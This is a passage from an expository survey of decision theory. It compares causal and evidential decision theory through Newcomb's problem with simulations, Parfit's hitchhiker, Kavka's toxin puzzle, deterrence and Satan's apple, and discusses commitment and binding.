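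Armstrong (2011) develops anthropic decision theory, a rule for agents in situations like these, from what he calls "self-confirming linkings". Roughly, these are beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected that come true when the agents hold them. If both twins believe that they will choose alike, and each picks the better of the two matching outcomes, they will choose alike and both become rich. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory. The theory resembles EDT more than CDT, so it doesn't help someone who wants the million while choosing by causal effects.

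### Not knowing whether the prediction has been made

A CDT agent may be able to follow the policy she would have chosen in advance, even if nothing binds her to it. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes at six because she is sure that the predictor made its forecast at noon. But suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of her. It seems to the simulated agent that she is standing in front of the boxes at six. If the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated, she can't be sure that the forecast has already been made.

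Cooper and colleagues work through this case with a credence of one half that she is the simulation. If she is, then her choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Overall, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

The agent has made no commitment and has considered only the causal effects of her act. CDT recommends one-boxing because she might be the simulation, in which case she could still influence the prediction. One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

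The simulated agent must not be able to tell that she is simulated, or her choice may no longer be a good guide to what the real agent does. Carlsmith imagines a simulated room with writing on the wall that reveals this. The simulated agent could then one-box to get the box filled, while the real agent, seeing no such writing, would take both boxes.

A less accurate predictor complicates the credences. Cooper and colleagues consider one that fills the box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if she two-boxes. In advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. They model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the agent and fills the box with probability 0.5. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes.

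If the coin lands tails, two agents face the choice, one simulated and one real, but if it lands heads, only the real one does. How confident should an agent facing the boxes be that the coin landed tails? This is the same question as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical debate in 2000. Researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first awakening before the second. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only a third of the expected awakenings follow heads.

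| The agent's possible position | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent, coin landed heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real agent, coin landed tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, coin landed tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under CDT with halfing, the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250. With thirding, the difference is 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing with either method.

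Whether the agent is a thirder or a halfer would matter if the prize were smaller. With a prize of $2,500 instead of $1 million, one-boxing is still the better policy in advance, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. When she faces the boxes, a thirder prefers one-boxing by about $167, but a halfer prefers two-boxing by $125. In advance, one-boxing raises the chance of the prize by 50 percentage points and gives up a certain $1,000, so the prize has to exceed $2,000. The thirder is half as likely to be the simulation as the real agent, so her threshold is also $2,000. The halfer is only a third as likely to be the simulation as the real agent, which raises her threshold to $3,000.

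### Which policies CDT permits

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They consider an agent whose policy gives a probability to each available act. Other parts of her surroundings, such as a predictor or a twin, may respond to that policy. Cooper and colleagues call these "dependants" and use a *dependence function* to specify how each one will behave for each policy the agent might have.

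Here, the best policy ex ante is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it. EDT evaluates policies in advance this way, and CDT agrees if the evaluation is made from a point before everything that depends on the agent. So one-boxing may be the best policy ex ante even against a predictor that read the agent's DNA at birth, although CDT would never have recommended that she bind herself to one-boxing in that case.

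Cooper and colleagues use a version of CDT that permits a policy if, given that the agent expects to follow it, no single act would do better. The agent considers changing only her present act and holds fixed what happens at every other decision point. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if all the dependants are exact copies of the agent, a thirder who follows CDT is always permitted to follow the ex ante best policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to dependants that aren't exact copies.

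Some dependence functions describe what a dependant would do if it ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and responded to the results. The agent can then treat herself as possibly being any of those simulations and apply thirding. Other functions don't fit this description exactly. For these, Cooper and colleagues use a method that works whenever the function is differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in the agent's policy produces a small and smoothly varying response. It weights the agent's credence in being a dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to her policy. With either method, CDT permits a policy π exactly when

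∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

Here E[u | π] is the policy's ex ante value, and the derivative measures how fast that value rises if the agent shifts her policy slightly toward always doing a. The ex ante best policy passes this test, because if a small shift improved it, it wouldn't be the best. But other policies can also pass, either because small shifts make them worse while a large one would make them better, or because the derivative is zero. So the result is only that the best policies are among those CDT permits.

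Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first occasion, and if she defects even once it counts as defecting. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only Theodora defects and 2 if both defect. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

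F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Across the two occasions there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, who is a thirder, has credence 6/7 that she is simulated.

CDT then permits her to follow any of three policies. The best one, cooperating with probability about 0.88, has an ex ante value of about 2.19. The second is never to cooperate, which is worth 2.08. CDT permits this because, if she expects all her counterparts to defect, a single cooperating simulation would be outvoted by the other two and change nothing, while the real Dorothea would lose 2 by cooperating. The third, cooperating with probability about 0.36, is worth only about 1.68, the lowest value of any available policy.

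CDT permits this worst policy because the value of a policy, plotted against the probability of cooperating, has zero slope there. An agent is unlikely to stay with it, because expecting to cooperate slightly more or less often would give her a reason to move further in that direction. Always defecting is harder to dismiss, because an agent who expects to defect has no reason under CDT to start cooperating, even though another permitted policy would leave her better off. CDT permits the advance policy given her self-locating beliefs, but those beliefs don't lead her to it. This difficulty doesn't arise in the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulator. The value of a policy there rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, so CDT permits only one-boxing for certain.

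If the dependence is continuous but not differentiable, the result is weaker. Cooper and colleagues show that a series of problems involving simulations can approximate such a problem ever more closely. CDT permits a best policy in each problem in the series, and these policies get ever closer to the best policies of the original problem.

The method fails entirely when the dependence is discontinuous, as it is with Nozick's original predictor, which leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose by tossing a coin. An agent who is certain to one-box gets the million, but one who would one-box with probability 0.999 does not.

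This causes trouble when two predictors of this kind examine the agent and the box stays empty only if both reject her. The best policy is to one-box for certain, since both will reject her if she has any other policy. Suppose she expects to follow this policy but considers a single departure from it. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. If she is inside one predictor's forecast, taking both boxes might make that predictor reject her, but the other will still accept her and the box will still be full. Taking both boxes therefore looks better as long as she gives some credence to being the real agent, however she divides the rest between the two forecasts.

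She could avoid this conclusion by giving some credence to being inside the second forecast after the first predictor has rejected her, but she knows this never happens to someone with her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a discontinuous problem in which no theory of self-locating belief makes CDT permit the best policy if the theory gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to situations that have no chance of occurring.

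Even when the mathematics works, the beliefs it requires may be hard to accept. A predictor that reads DNA contains nothing that resembles a person deciding about boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with such a prediction, if what matters is that it matches what she does. They also let her give credence to being in a position where she would see something different from what she sees now. Otherwise CDT could fail to permit cooperation between twins who wear shoes of different colors, because each could look down and see which twin she was. To cooperate, Dorothea would have to take seriously that she might be Theodora, even while looking at her own shoes. Someone already committed to the advance policy may be happy to adopt such beliefs, but they give a causal decision theorist no independent reason to follow that policy.

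### What the simulation cares about

The argument from simulation also depends on the agent's goals. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in a box that somebody else will open. Carlsmith points out that this matters to her only if she cares about that person.

He first supposes that the real and simulated agents both care only about how much money the real one gets. Each has credence one half that she is the simulation and is 99% confident that the other will one-box.

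| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| If she is the simulation | 1,000,010 | 10 |
| If she is real | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Overall | 995,005 | 495,505 |

The difference is again $499,500. Suppose instead that each cares only about herself, and that the predictor will shut down the simulation once it has chosen. If she is the simulation, she gets nothing either way. If she is real and 99% confident that the simulation two-boxed, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Halving these amounts, since there is an even chance that she is real, gives $5,000 and $5,500, so she takes both boxes. A different expectation about the simulation would change both totals equally, so two-boxing would still be ahead by $500.

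Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning one utility to each final outcome, which the agent uses wherever she thinks she might be. They describe Dorothea as self-interested, but when she considers that she may be a simulation run by Theodora, she still tries to shorten the real Dorothea's prison sentence, because her goal refers to Dorothea by name rather than to whoever is doing the thinking.

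One might answer that the simulation *should* care about the real agent, who has the same memories and character. Carlsmith replies that this criticizes the agent's goals but doesn't defend one-boxing for an agent who lacks that concern. He accepts that CDT can recommend one-boxing to agents who care about their counterparts, but asks what it offers those who don't.

The two programs in their separate rooms show the same limitation. Suppose neither knows which room it is in. Keeping the money gains it $1,000 in either room, so uncertainty about its location gives a selfish program no reason to send. If each program cares about both of them, it will send even when it knows which room it is in.

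In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs both uncertainty about whether she is the simulation and concern for the real agent, though again only a little concern. With credence one half that she is the simulation, she will one-box if the simulated agent would value a dollar for the real one at more than a tenth of a cent. A selfish agent who learns of the game at nine and expects the predictor to simulate her at noon could therefore profit by changing her goal from "money for me" to "money for whoever faces the real boxes". CDT would recommend the change because it would lead the simulated agent to one-box, which would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would have to change her goal before noon, just as she would have to fit a lock by then if she wanted to use one to stop herself from taking both boxes.

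## Promises, threats and the toxin puzzle

Other people can respond to what an agent would do without copying or simulating her. A lender judges whether she will repay, and an enemy judges whether she will fight back. When their responses depend on her disposition, CDT may favor one disposition in advance and later recommend acting against it, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

### A ride out of the desert

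Derek Parfit devised the best-known case of this kind, and *Functional Decision Theory* gives a version with figures. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city, provided she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver leaves her behind, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

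Suppose the driver judges people who would pay and people who wouldn't equally well. In the desert, the two policies are worth:

Paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Not paying: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Under CDT, the policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than the policy of not paying, so the agent should buy any lock that costs less than that. Once she reaches the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows the driver has rescued her. If she knows in the desert that she will follow CDT or EDT, she can't honestly say she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

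*Functional Decision Theory* treats this problem as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes makes the payoffs match. Keeping the money after a rescue is then worth the same as taking two full boxes, paying is worth the same as taking only the second, and dying is worth the $1,000 still available when the second box is empty. Yet some philosophers think an agent should pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation in the paper is that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the hitchhiker's life.

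If the hitchhiker values keeping her word at more than $1,000, CDT recommends paying once she reaches the city. She can then honestly promise in the desert to pay, without needing a way to bind herself. The policy she would choose in advance conflicts with the act CDT later recommends only if she cares about nothing except money and survival, or if her concern for the driver is too weak to outweigh the $1,000.

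Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, describes a more ordinary promise. A buyer without cash wants a $100 painting from a seller who leaves tomorrow for somewhere remote, where it would be too costly to sue. The seller hands over the painting today because he believes the buyer is committed to paying. Verbeek calls this an "autonomous effect", a term he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, because it comes from the buyer's commitment to pay rather than from the payment itself. By tomorrow the buyer has the painting, and a buyer who looks only at what his next act will cause has no reason to send the money.

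### McClennen's game

McClennen's trust game has the same structure, with the driver as Row and the hitchhiker as Column. In the table, No-D means that Row trusts Column, No-U means that Column cooperates, and Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | (4, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Row plays D | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Column does better by playing U whatever Row does, so Row, who moves first, would get 1 from No-D and 2 from D. Row therefore plays D, Column plays U, and each gets 2, although both would prefer (4, 3).

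McClennen blames Column for this result. Unlike a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would play No-D if it expected Column to play No-U, since its payoff would then be 4 instead of 3. Row avoids No-D only because Column is ready to play U.

Before Row moves, CDT recommends that Column bind itself to No-U. Suppose the device for doing this reduces Column's payoff by 0.2. Row can then safely play No-D, and the result is (4, 2.8). Column gets 0.8 more than in the unbound game, and would benefit from any such device that reduced its payoff by less than 1. If Row plays No-D without any device in place, CDT recommends that Column play U and get 4.

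The device works only if Row knows about it. If Row doubts the commitment and plays D, Column gets 1, its worst result. By our calculation, if Row has confidence q that Column is bound, No-D is worth 1 + 3q to Row and D is worth 2 + q, so Row prefers No-D only if q is above 1/2. Yudkowsky suggests that Column would be wiser to commit to No-U only if Row plays No-D. D is then worth 2 to Row whatever q is, so Row prefers No-D if q is above 1/3. If Column fails to convince Row, it gets 2 instead of 1.

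### Foresight and resolve

McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice offers Column a way to avoid paying for the device. He developed it for agents whose preferences over gambles violate expected utility theory and who may therefore come to dislike their own plans. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* distinguishes it from two older models of such agents. A *myopic* chooser does whatever looks best at each point and so may abandon her plan. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will later want to do and rejects any plan that she would abandon. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when she would rather not take a step it requires.

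A sophisticated Column knows that it would play U after No-D, so it doesn't rely on itself to stick to No-U without a commitment device. It gets 2 without a device and 2.8 with one. A resolute Column gets 3, provided Row can tell that it is resolute. McClennen concludes that sophisticated choosers get only a second-best outcome, because they have to spend resources on controlling themselves. Yudkowsky adds that it would be better still to use a decision rule that never requires resolve, because it recommends the same act in advance and when the time comes to act.

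According to Lotito, McClennen sees an agent as a series of selves, each with its own preferences. He thinks resolute choice, in which the later self goes along with the earlier self's plan, is feasible when both selves do better under it than under sophisticated choice. The hitchhiker in the city meets this condition because she is alive and $1,000 poorer, whereas a sophisticated hitchhiker without a lock would probably be dead.

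A causal decision theorist will answer that the hitchhiker, once in the city, will live whether or not she pays, so she does better to keep the $1,000. This answer relies on what McClennen calls separability, the principle that an agent should treat her remaining choices as she would if she faced them with no history. A woman who simply found herself in the city would have no reason to give a stranger $1,000, so under separability the hitchhiker has none either. McClennen rejects separability because agents who follow it do worse by their own standards. Like Greene, who argues for following the plan that was best at the beginning, he judges rules of choice by their success.

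Resolve also gives less definite guidance to two people than to one. Lotito extends the theory to games in which two players alternate moves, and finds that some have two outcomes that both players prefer to the sophisticated one. Resolving to reach an outcome that is better for everybody doesn't determine which of these to aim for, and she suggests that the players would have to bargain.

### The toxin puzzle

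In Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), the agent can back out without breaking a promise. A billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind.

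Suppose the money is worth 100 to her and the illness costs her 10:

| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink at midnight | 90 | 100 |
| Has no such intention | −10 | 0 |

Before midnight, CDT favors any step that would give her the intention to drink, even one that would also make her drink, as long as the payment outweighs the step's drawbacks. After midnight, drinking can't affect the payment, so CDT recommends not drinking.

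Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that the person offered the money can't win it. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, so she will have no good reason to drink the toxin and a substantial reason to avoid the pain. She knows this tonight, and nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. So she can't form the intention, however much she would gain by it.

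This is the sophisticated chooser's predicament again, and she can avoid it by binding herself in advance, if the billionaire allows it. If she signs a contract before midnight that fines her 20 unless she drinks, drinking will leave her 10 worse off and refusing will leave her 20 worse off. She can then sincerely intend to drink, and she ends up with 90.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the perfect scanner with a lie detector that makes mistakes, and he puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70–80%. With our payoffs and a detector that is right 75% of the time, an agent who sincerely intends to drink, and then drinks, expects 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65, while one who lies about her intention expects 0.25 × 100 = 25. Sincerity has the higher expected payoff whenever the accuracy exceeds 55%. But Wapner concludes that a model of this kind is useless to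 a rational player, because the action it recommends is irrational.

The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards an act that it foresees. Suppose the agent could take a pill that made her sincerely intend to drink tonight and wore off at breakfast. She would gain 100, compared with 90 from the contract, so CDT would recommend the pill over the contract if both had the same price. The pill would not help against Newcomb's predictor, who would foresee that it wears off before she chooses. Whether it would help the hitchhiker depends on what the driver can detect. *Functional Decision Theory* introduces the driver as a lie detector and later treats her as predicting whether the agent will pay. A driver who detects only lies would give a free ride to someone whose sincere intention wears off on the way. CDT therefore recommends, in advance, whichever way of producing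 what the other party rewards leaves the agent best off, and this need not include doing the later act.

### Whether a rational disposition makes the act rational

In these cases, everyone can agree that the agent would benefit from being disposed to pay, play No-U or drink. Philosophers disagree about whether it follows that she should act that way when the time comes. *Functional Decision Theory* briefly argues that it does, because if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reject this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. The paper defends its argument with the same appeal to outcomes that causal decision theorists reject in Newcomb's problem.

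David Gauthier defended a similar inference while still holding that rational agents pursue their own interests. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that such an agent would choose to become a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with others of the same disposition instead of working out each time whether cheating would benefit her. She has good self-interested reasons to adopt this disposition, and Gauthier held that the acts it leads to are also rational.

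Parfit, Kavka and David Lewis hold instead that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it would be odd to say his ravings are rational too.

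Gauthier could reply that the drug bypasses the man's reasoning, as a lock would. Verbeek notes that Gauthier carefully distinguished his dispositions from psychological devices for removing options. But if the disposition works through the agent's reasoning, she must have some reason to drink when the toxin is in front of her. Gauthier answers that she should compare whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings her 90, and doing neither brings her 0, so drinking is part of the better course.

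She seems to have a third course, with a payoff of 100, which is to intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind. As Levy explains, Gauthier denies that she could adopt this course. If she secretly plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. That is a good reply to someone planning before midnight, but it doesn't help the following afternoon, when she has the money and can decline to drink without having planned to.

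Levy's main objection is that Gauthier judges the course of action and the act of drinking by different standards. Gauthier calls the course rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course. By the same standard, drinking is rational only if it has a better outcome than not drinking, and its outcome is worse by 10. Gauthier says that people do better in the long run if they stick to beneficial courses of action. Levy replies that this could be true even if some of the steps were irrational. The agent would also profit from believing that drinking is rational, but this doesn't show that it is, since a belief can be useful and false.

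Levy thinks Gauthier must show why an act's rationality should depend on the course of action it belongs to. Levy has shown that Gauthier lacks an argument for this, but not that the claim is false. Someone who thinks we should evaluate courses of action first will not accept that the same standard applies separately to each step.

Verbeek sees the underlying choice as between two views of how reasons for intentions relate to reasons for acts. On the "primacy of action" view, an agent should intend only what she has independent reason to do, so the million dollars gives her no reason to intend to drink the toxin. On the "primacy of intention" view, the reasons for the intention, including its autonomous effects, determine whether the act is rational. Parfit's position fits neither view, because he allows that an intention can be rational when the act is not.

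An intention might also supply a new reason to act. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons*, objects that people could then create reasons just by making decisions, even unjustified ones. He thinks intentions are subject only to requirements of consistency. If so, an agent who intends to drink and doesn't is inconsistent, but she can avoid this by giving up the intention, which no longer earns her anything.

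### Plans and regret

Michael Bratman takes a position between ignoring past plans and always following them. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) starts from how people settle on partial plans, fill them in over time and then carry them out. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) explains why people should not reconsider such plans unless they get new information. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they would lose the benefit of planning if they reopened every question. For example, someone who has decided to attend a conference no longer considers going to a faculty meeting at the same hour. She still could go, but it would not be rational while her plan stands.

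Some plans should still be abandoned. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) describes Bratman's test, which is to consider how one will feel at "plan's end" about having carried the plan out. Verbeek's modern Ulysses is walking home to dinner and expects to want to join his friends when he passes their favorite bar. He should stick to his plan if he will later be glad that he went home. If the agent in the toxin puzzle drinks, she will look back on a day of pain that earned her nothing, since the money was already hers. She should not drink, and because she can foresee this, on Bratman's view she has no way to form the intention to drink. Levy counts Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's argument.

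The test treats a temporary shift in preferences differently from stable preferences. Ulysses's preferences shift for an evening and then shift back, so he would later regret abandoning his original plan. The hitchhiker wants the same things in the desert, in the city and a week afterwards. If she cares only about money and pays, she will still wish a week later that she had kept the $1,000. Bratman's view therefore supports resisting temptation but gives a CDT agent no reason to pay the driver.

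Gauthier could object that whether she has regrets depends on what she looks back on. She may regret the payment, but she won't regret having been someone who would pay, because otherwise she would probably have died. Bratman's test is about carrying out the intention, so it already compares paying with not paying. Someone who thinks she should compare whole courses of action will want a different test.

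### When a threat fails

Kavka came to the toxin puzzle through his work on nuclear deterrence, which puts more pressure on Gauthier's inference than the toxin does. Take a government that can threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack would cost it 100. Retaliating would protect nobody and would kill many more people, which the government counts as a further loss of 10. Its enemy will attack with probability 1% if it expects retaliation and 20% if it doesn't. The two policies are then worth:

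Retaliate if attacked: 0.01 × (−110) = −1.1

Don't retaliate: 0.20 × (−100) = −20

In advance, CDT favors being disposed to retaliate, and it would recommend paying up to 18.9 for a system that retaliates automatically. After an attack, deterrence has failed and retaliating would raise the total loss from 100 to 110, so CDT recommends holding back.

The hitchhiker has to pay only if her disposition has worked, while the government has to retaliate only if its disposition has failed. In 1986 Gauthier held that a commitment is rational if it offers better expected payoffs than the alternatives. The threat meets this condition, so on this view retaliation would be rational too. Verbeek reports that in 1994 Gauthier narrowed the view to rule out commitments that might not benefit the agent. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff (2022) quotes a condition that Gauthier places on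 carrying out a commitment, which is that the agent must expect her life to go better than it would have gone if she had made no commitment.

We can apply this condition to each case at the moment when the agent has to act. The units differ from row to row:

| Situation | Carry out the plan | Abandon it | Expected result with no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | −1,000 | 0 | −990,000 |
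| Column after No-D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Toxin, with the money paid | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Government after an attack | −110 | −100 | −20 |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | −100 | 0 | 0 |

CDT compares carrying out the plan with abandoning it, and recommends abandoning it in every row. Gauthier's condition compares carrying out the plan with never having made a commitment. It supports paying the driver, playing No-U and drinking the toxin, but not retaliating or handing over $100 after tails. Retaliating leaves the government worse off than if it had never made the threat, because even if it thinks the attack would have come anyway, it would then have lost only 100. McClennen's requirement that both the earlier and later selves benefit gives the same verdicts, since the later self gains nothing from a threat that has failed.

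Gauthier can therefore keep the link between disposition and act only by denying that it is rational to adopt the deterrent disposition. If the enemy knows that the government follows Gauthier's condition, it will not expect retaliation, and the government's prospects fall from −1.1 to −20. Anyone who instead infers from the value of the threat that the government should carry it out must accept killing many people for a benefit that is no longer possible. Parfit, Kavka and Lewis can say that the disposition was worth having and that retaliation would still be irrational. CDT implies the same, so it recommends building the automatic system before a crisis and switching it off once an attack has begun.

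## Satan's apple and the value of being able to bind oneself

In most of the cases so far, somebody else predicts or responds to what the agent would do. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which an agent who follows CDT ruins herself without anyone predicting or responding to what she would do.

### One piece at a time

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second thirty seconds later, the third fifteen seconds after that, and so on, so he will have offered her every piece within two minutes. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. She will lose her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her, if she accepts infinitely many pieces, but not if she accepts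 only finitely many. She knows all this, and she thinks her choice about one piece neither influences her other choices nor gives her evidence about them.

If Eve is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, she will be expelled whether or not she accepts the first. If she is going to accept only finitely many of the others, accepting the first won't get her expelled. Accepting it gains her 1/2 in either case, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she eats the whole apple. She gains 1 from the apple and loses 10 by being expelled, which leaves her nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

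With a finite apple, this wouldn't happen. Suppose there were a hundred pieces and Eve lost her place only by accepting them all. After eating ninety-nine, she would see that she would lose 10 by accepting the last piece, and refuse it. If she followed CDT, she would eat everything but the smallest piece, which is the best she could do. The infinite version has no last piece, and no single choice determines whether she stays or leaves.

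Eve's preferences stay the same throughout the two minutes, and she learns nothing that surprises her. She also keeps her influence over her fate, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, who loses it at noon. At every offer she has accepted only finitely many pieces, so she could still stay in the Garden by refusing the rest. Her difficulty is that no single choice settles which pieces she takes overall, as a plan would.

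We can see this in how much Eve would pay for a lock. A lock that made her refuse every piece from then on would be worth 9 before the first offer, 9.5 after the first piece, and amounts approaching 10 after that. (In Newcomb's problem, the lock becomes a disadvantage as soon as the predictor has made its forecast.) Once locked, Eve would pay a little for a key that released her for a single piece, but far more to avoid a key that released her for all of them.

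### Choosing all at once

If Satan asked Eve to decide about every piece in a single choice, CDT would not require her to take them all. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing from finitely many outfits. If your green pants go better than any other pants with whatever else you might wear, then the best outfit must include them, since you could improve any outfit that didn't. This argument assumes that there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection of pieces, because taking the first *n* is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and taking one more would always be better.

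Eve can reasonably pick some large finite number of pieces. Meacham adopts a rule that in such situations an agent may choose any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit. If the margin were a millionth of a unit, Eve could stop after twenty pieces.

But resolving to stop doesn't help Eve when Satan offers the pieces one by one. Suppose she plans to take the first million pieces and no more. When he offers her the next piece, taking it is still better than refusing it, so she abandons the plan if she follows CDT. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, she is rationally required to get herself expelled.

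To make this easier to believe, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve's successive choices with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 knows that nothing he does will influence the others. Whatever they do, Eve is better off if he accepts his piece. If he thinks the other advisers resemble him, refusing would be evidence that they will refuse too, and EDT would count that as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject that reason.

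They also reject the view that each of Eve's choices is rational but the pattern is not, because people make particular decisions at particular times, and a norm that applied only to whole sequences would give nobody a reason to do anything. Arntzenius (2007) later proposes in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Eve can foresee that she will regret the sequence, but she won't regret any single choice in it, because each one gave her more apple and made no difference to whether she stayed.

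The result depends on her beliefs about influence. If she thought that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, CDT would recommend refusing. A lock would also have to be very reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each piece would ruin her. If the slips are independent, then with probability 1 she will slip infinitely often over infinitely many offers.

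### Two bets on an infinite lottery

Infinity can also make the plan differ from the later act when there are only two decisions to make. Suppose God picks a natural number, and an agent considers every number equally likely and has credence 1/2 that it is even. God will then tell her which of these groups contains it: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. Each group has one odd number and two even ones, so whichever group God names, her credence that the number is even will rise to 2/3.

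Arntzenius and colleagues show that someone with credences like these can lose money for certain by taking bets that each look favorable. Suppose, for example (the stakes are ours), that before God names the group, she is offered a bet that wins $6 on odd and loses $5 on even, which she values at 50 cents. Afterwards, she is offered a second bet that wins $4 on even and loses $7 on odd, which she then values at about 33 cents. If she takes both, she loses $1 whatever the number is. She can see this in advance, so she has reason to bind herself to decline the second bet.

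This agent's credences change, so her optimization target changes too, unlike Eve's. She learns something true and conditionalizes on it, as the orchard grower did. But the grower's credence in frost before the forecast was the average of the credences she might have after it. This agent's credence is 1/2 now and will certainly be 2/3 later, which is possible only because there are infinitely many things she might learn.

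### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people can end up worse off because they cannot bind themselves, without having been irrational. Meacham generalizes this into the *Binding Principle*, which they confirmed to him as their view. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

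The principle needs a restriction, which Meacham credits to Elga. A rule could require people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. Its advice would be terrible only for people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to rules whose advice depends solely on the agent's current credences, utilities and options.

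Later writers disagree about what the original paper says. Schwarz reads it as concluding that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, while Meacham reads it as concluding that lacking this capacity is no defect. The text supports Meacham. In the 2003 draft, Arntzenius and colleagues write that lacking the capacity is "not, we say, a deficiency in rationality", and Meacham quotes nearly the same words from the version published in 2004. The paper also says that rational people should welcome the capacity and have reason to hope they possess it, which may be what Schwarz has in mind. The difference matters because Schwarz's reading implies that Eve falls short of ideal rationality, so a theory of ideal agents needn't account for what happens to her. In the paper's view, she is perfectly rational even though she ends up ruined.

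### Who would be rich

The Binding Principle would also help EDT in the argument about riches. Causal decision theorists use two cases to show that EDT can leave people poor too: Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and Arntzenius's bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which a predictor tells the bettor beforehand whether she will win. Under the principle, neither case would count against EDT.

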